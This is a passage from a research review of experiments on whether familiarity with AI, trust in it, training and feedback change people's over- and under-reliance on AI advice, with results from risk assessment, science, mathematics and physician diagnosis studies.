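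Participants were poor at judging when to rely on the algorithm. Their ratings of its accuracy did not rise with its actual performance on their 40 cases in any condition. Those who made their own prediction first tended to rate the algorithm lower when it had performed better. A defendant's race also affected how much weight participants gave the algorithm's prediction. When that prediction appeared with the case and was higher than people's usual estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Making their own prediction first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

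Green and Chen's experiment shows that the order and kind of information people receive can affect accuracy. It does not test whether familiarity changes trust or whether trust changes accuracy. Green and Chen asked participants how familiar they were with machine learning but did not try to change that familiarity, and they did not vary trust separately from the rest of each condition.

### Changing how the aid responds to trust

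The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (released in 2025, published in 2026) tracked people's trust in an AI from one decision to the next. Each participant answered 30 questions, which were about school science for most people and about diagnosing patients for a group of doctors. They answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments the researchers simulated the AI, which was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

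In the first experiment, the AI behaved the same way regardless of how much people trusted it. When it disagreed with their first answer, people who had just reported more trust were more likely to switch to its answer. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. People therefore relied on the AI too much when their trust was high, as the first view predicts, and too little when it was low, as the third view predicts.

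The correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching make the link look stronger than it is for individual decisions. The researchers calculated them from the average rate of switching at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and questions.

The researchers then made the AI respond to the user's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, the AI added reasons supporting its answer. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13–31%, and accuracy improved by 10–19%. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%, and accuracy improved by 8–20%.

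The next table gives results from a later experiment that used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to answer science questions. Each of the two conditions had 30 participants.

| | Same behaviour throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at these moments of low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

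Doctors who saw supporting reasons with every answer were less accurate than doctors who saw no reasons, perhaps because the reasons included many persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses.

In another experiment, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. This also reduced over-reliance, although they received no new information. The result suggests that trust does harm partly by making people think less about the advice, which would support the later part of the misplaced-trust explanation.

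The researchers changed how the AI behaved once people's trust was already high or low, but did not raise or lower trust at random. The experiments therefore show how to limit the mistakes people make at those moments, but do not establish that trust caused them. The comparison is also not fully random, because the AI's earlier explanations could affect who later reported high or low trust.

Trust depended partly on the AI's performance. In a separate analysis, people's current trust had a correlation of 0.35 with the AI's accuracy over the previous five questions. Much of the variation in trust must have had other causes, possibly including people's prior beliefs about AI.

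In one of the science tasks, frequent AI users relied on the AI only slightly more than other people did. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who used AI at least once a week switched 43.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for people who used it about once a month and 41.8% for the rest. The three groups accepted wrong advice 29.9%, 28.9% and 26.9% of the time. These differences are in the direction the misplaced-trust explanation predicts, but they are small, and how often people use AI is not the same as how much they know about it.

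### Teaching people about AI

Training trials come closest to changing familiarity itself. Puppart and Aru summarise two with encouraging results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that briefly warning people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and colleagues ran another experiment, described in He et al., in which lessons on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who performed well but made no difference to those who performed poorly. This fits the second view, particularly the idea that people need some ability before they can use what they learn.

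Puppart and Aru got a less encouraging result from 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 19 students to read a text that explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the eight recommendations were wrong.

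| Text | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

The full text clearly made students reject correct advice more often. It may also have made them reject wrong advice slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly better informed about its limitations, which they most needed to understand in this task.

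Rejecting wrong advice also helped less than it would with only two options, because students still had to solve the puzzle, which they did in only 22 of 69 such cases. Students who rejected correct advice could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. If both groups were equally good at solving puzzles after rejecting wrong advice, students who read the introduction would have got about 47% of all puzzles right, and those who read the full text about 40%.

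The trial therefore counts against the second view, at least for knowledge gained from a few minutes' reading. The result seems to fit the third view better, although the students became warier after a lesson rather than after long experience. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru did not measure whether the text changed trust in ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show why students rejected more advice.

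The content of a lesson may matter as much as how much people learn from it. Showing students examples of ChatGPT's mistakes made them less willing to follow its advice. In a 2020 experiment by Suresh and colleagues, short explanatory videos made people more willing to follow the system's advice. Both lessons increased familiarity, but neither made people clearly better at recognising wrong advice.

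A longer lesson with practice had better results in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). Clerc and colleagues compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised checking and improving their questions to a chatbot. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these left out information the chatbot needed.

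Pupils from the workshop used the incomplete questions 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. They used the complete ones almost as often as the others (74.4% against 79.2%). After using an incomplete question, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better.

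These results support the second view, because the trained pupils became more careful mainly where care was useful. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, not individual pupils at random. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Existing differences between the classes, or between pupils who were present and absent, could explain part of the result. Clerc and colleagues measured trust before the problems but did not test whether changes in trust explained the better performance.

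Another approach is to give people feedback on their own use of AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen participants received messages about how much help they had requested while practising fractions, and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer in a later test without AI by about 50%. Feedback can therefore change how much people depend on AI, but the experiment did not test whether participants could recognise wrong advice.

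Much longer training may not fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial that randomly gave doctors either correct AI advice or advice with some errors. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 doctors had 20 hours of AI training, and the errors appeared in three of six cases. The newsletter concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. But the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so training may still have reduced the bias.

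*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) also cannot show whether training helps, because all 72 doctors in the trial had training in AI and the researchers randomised only a prompt meant to help them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. To test the effect of training, researchers would need to assign it at random and give trained and untrained doctors the same mix of right and wrong advice.
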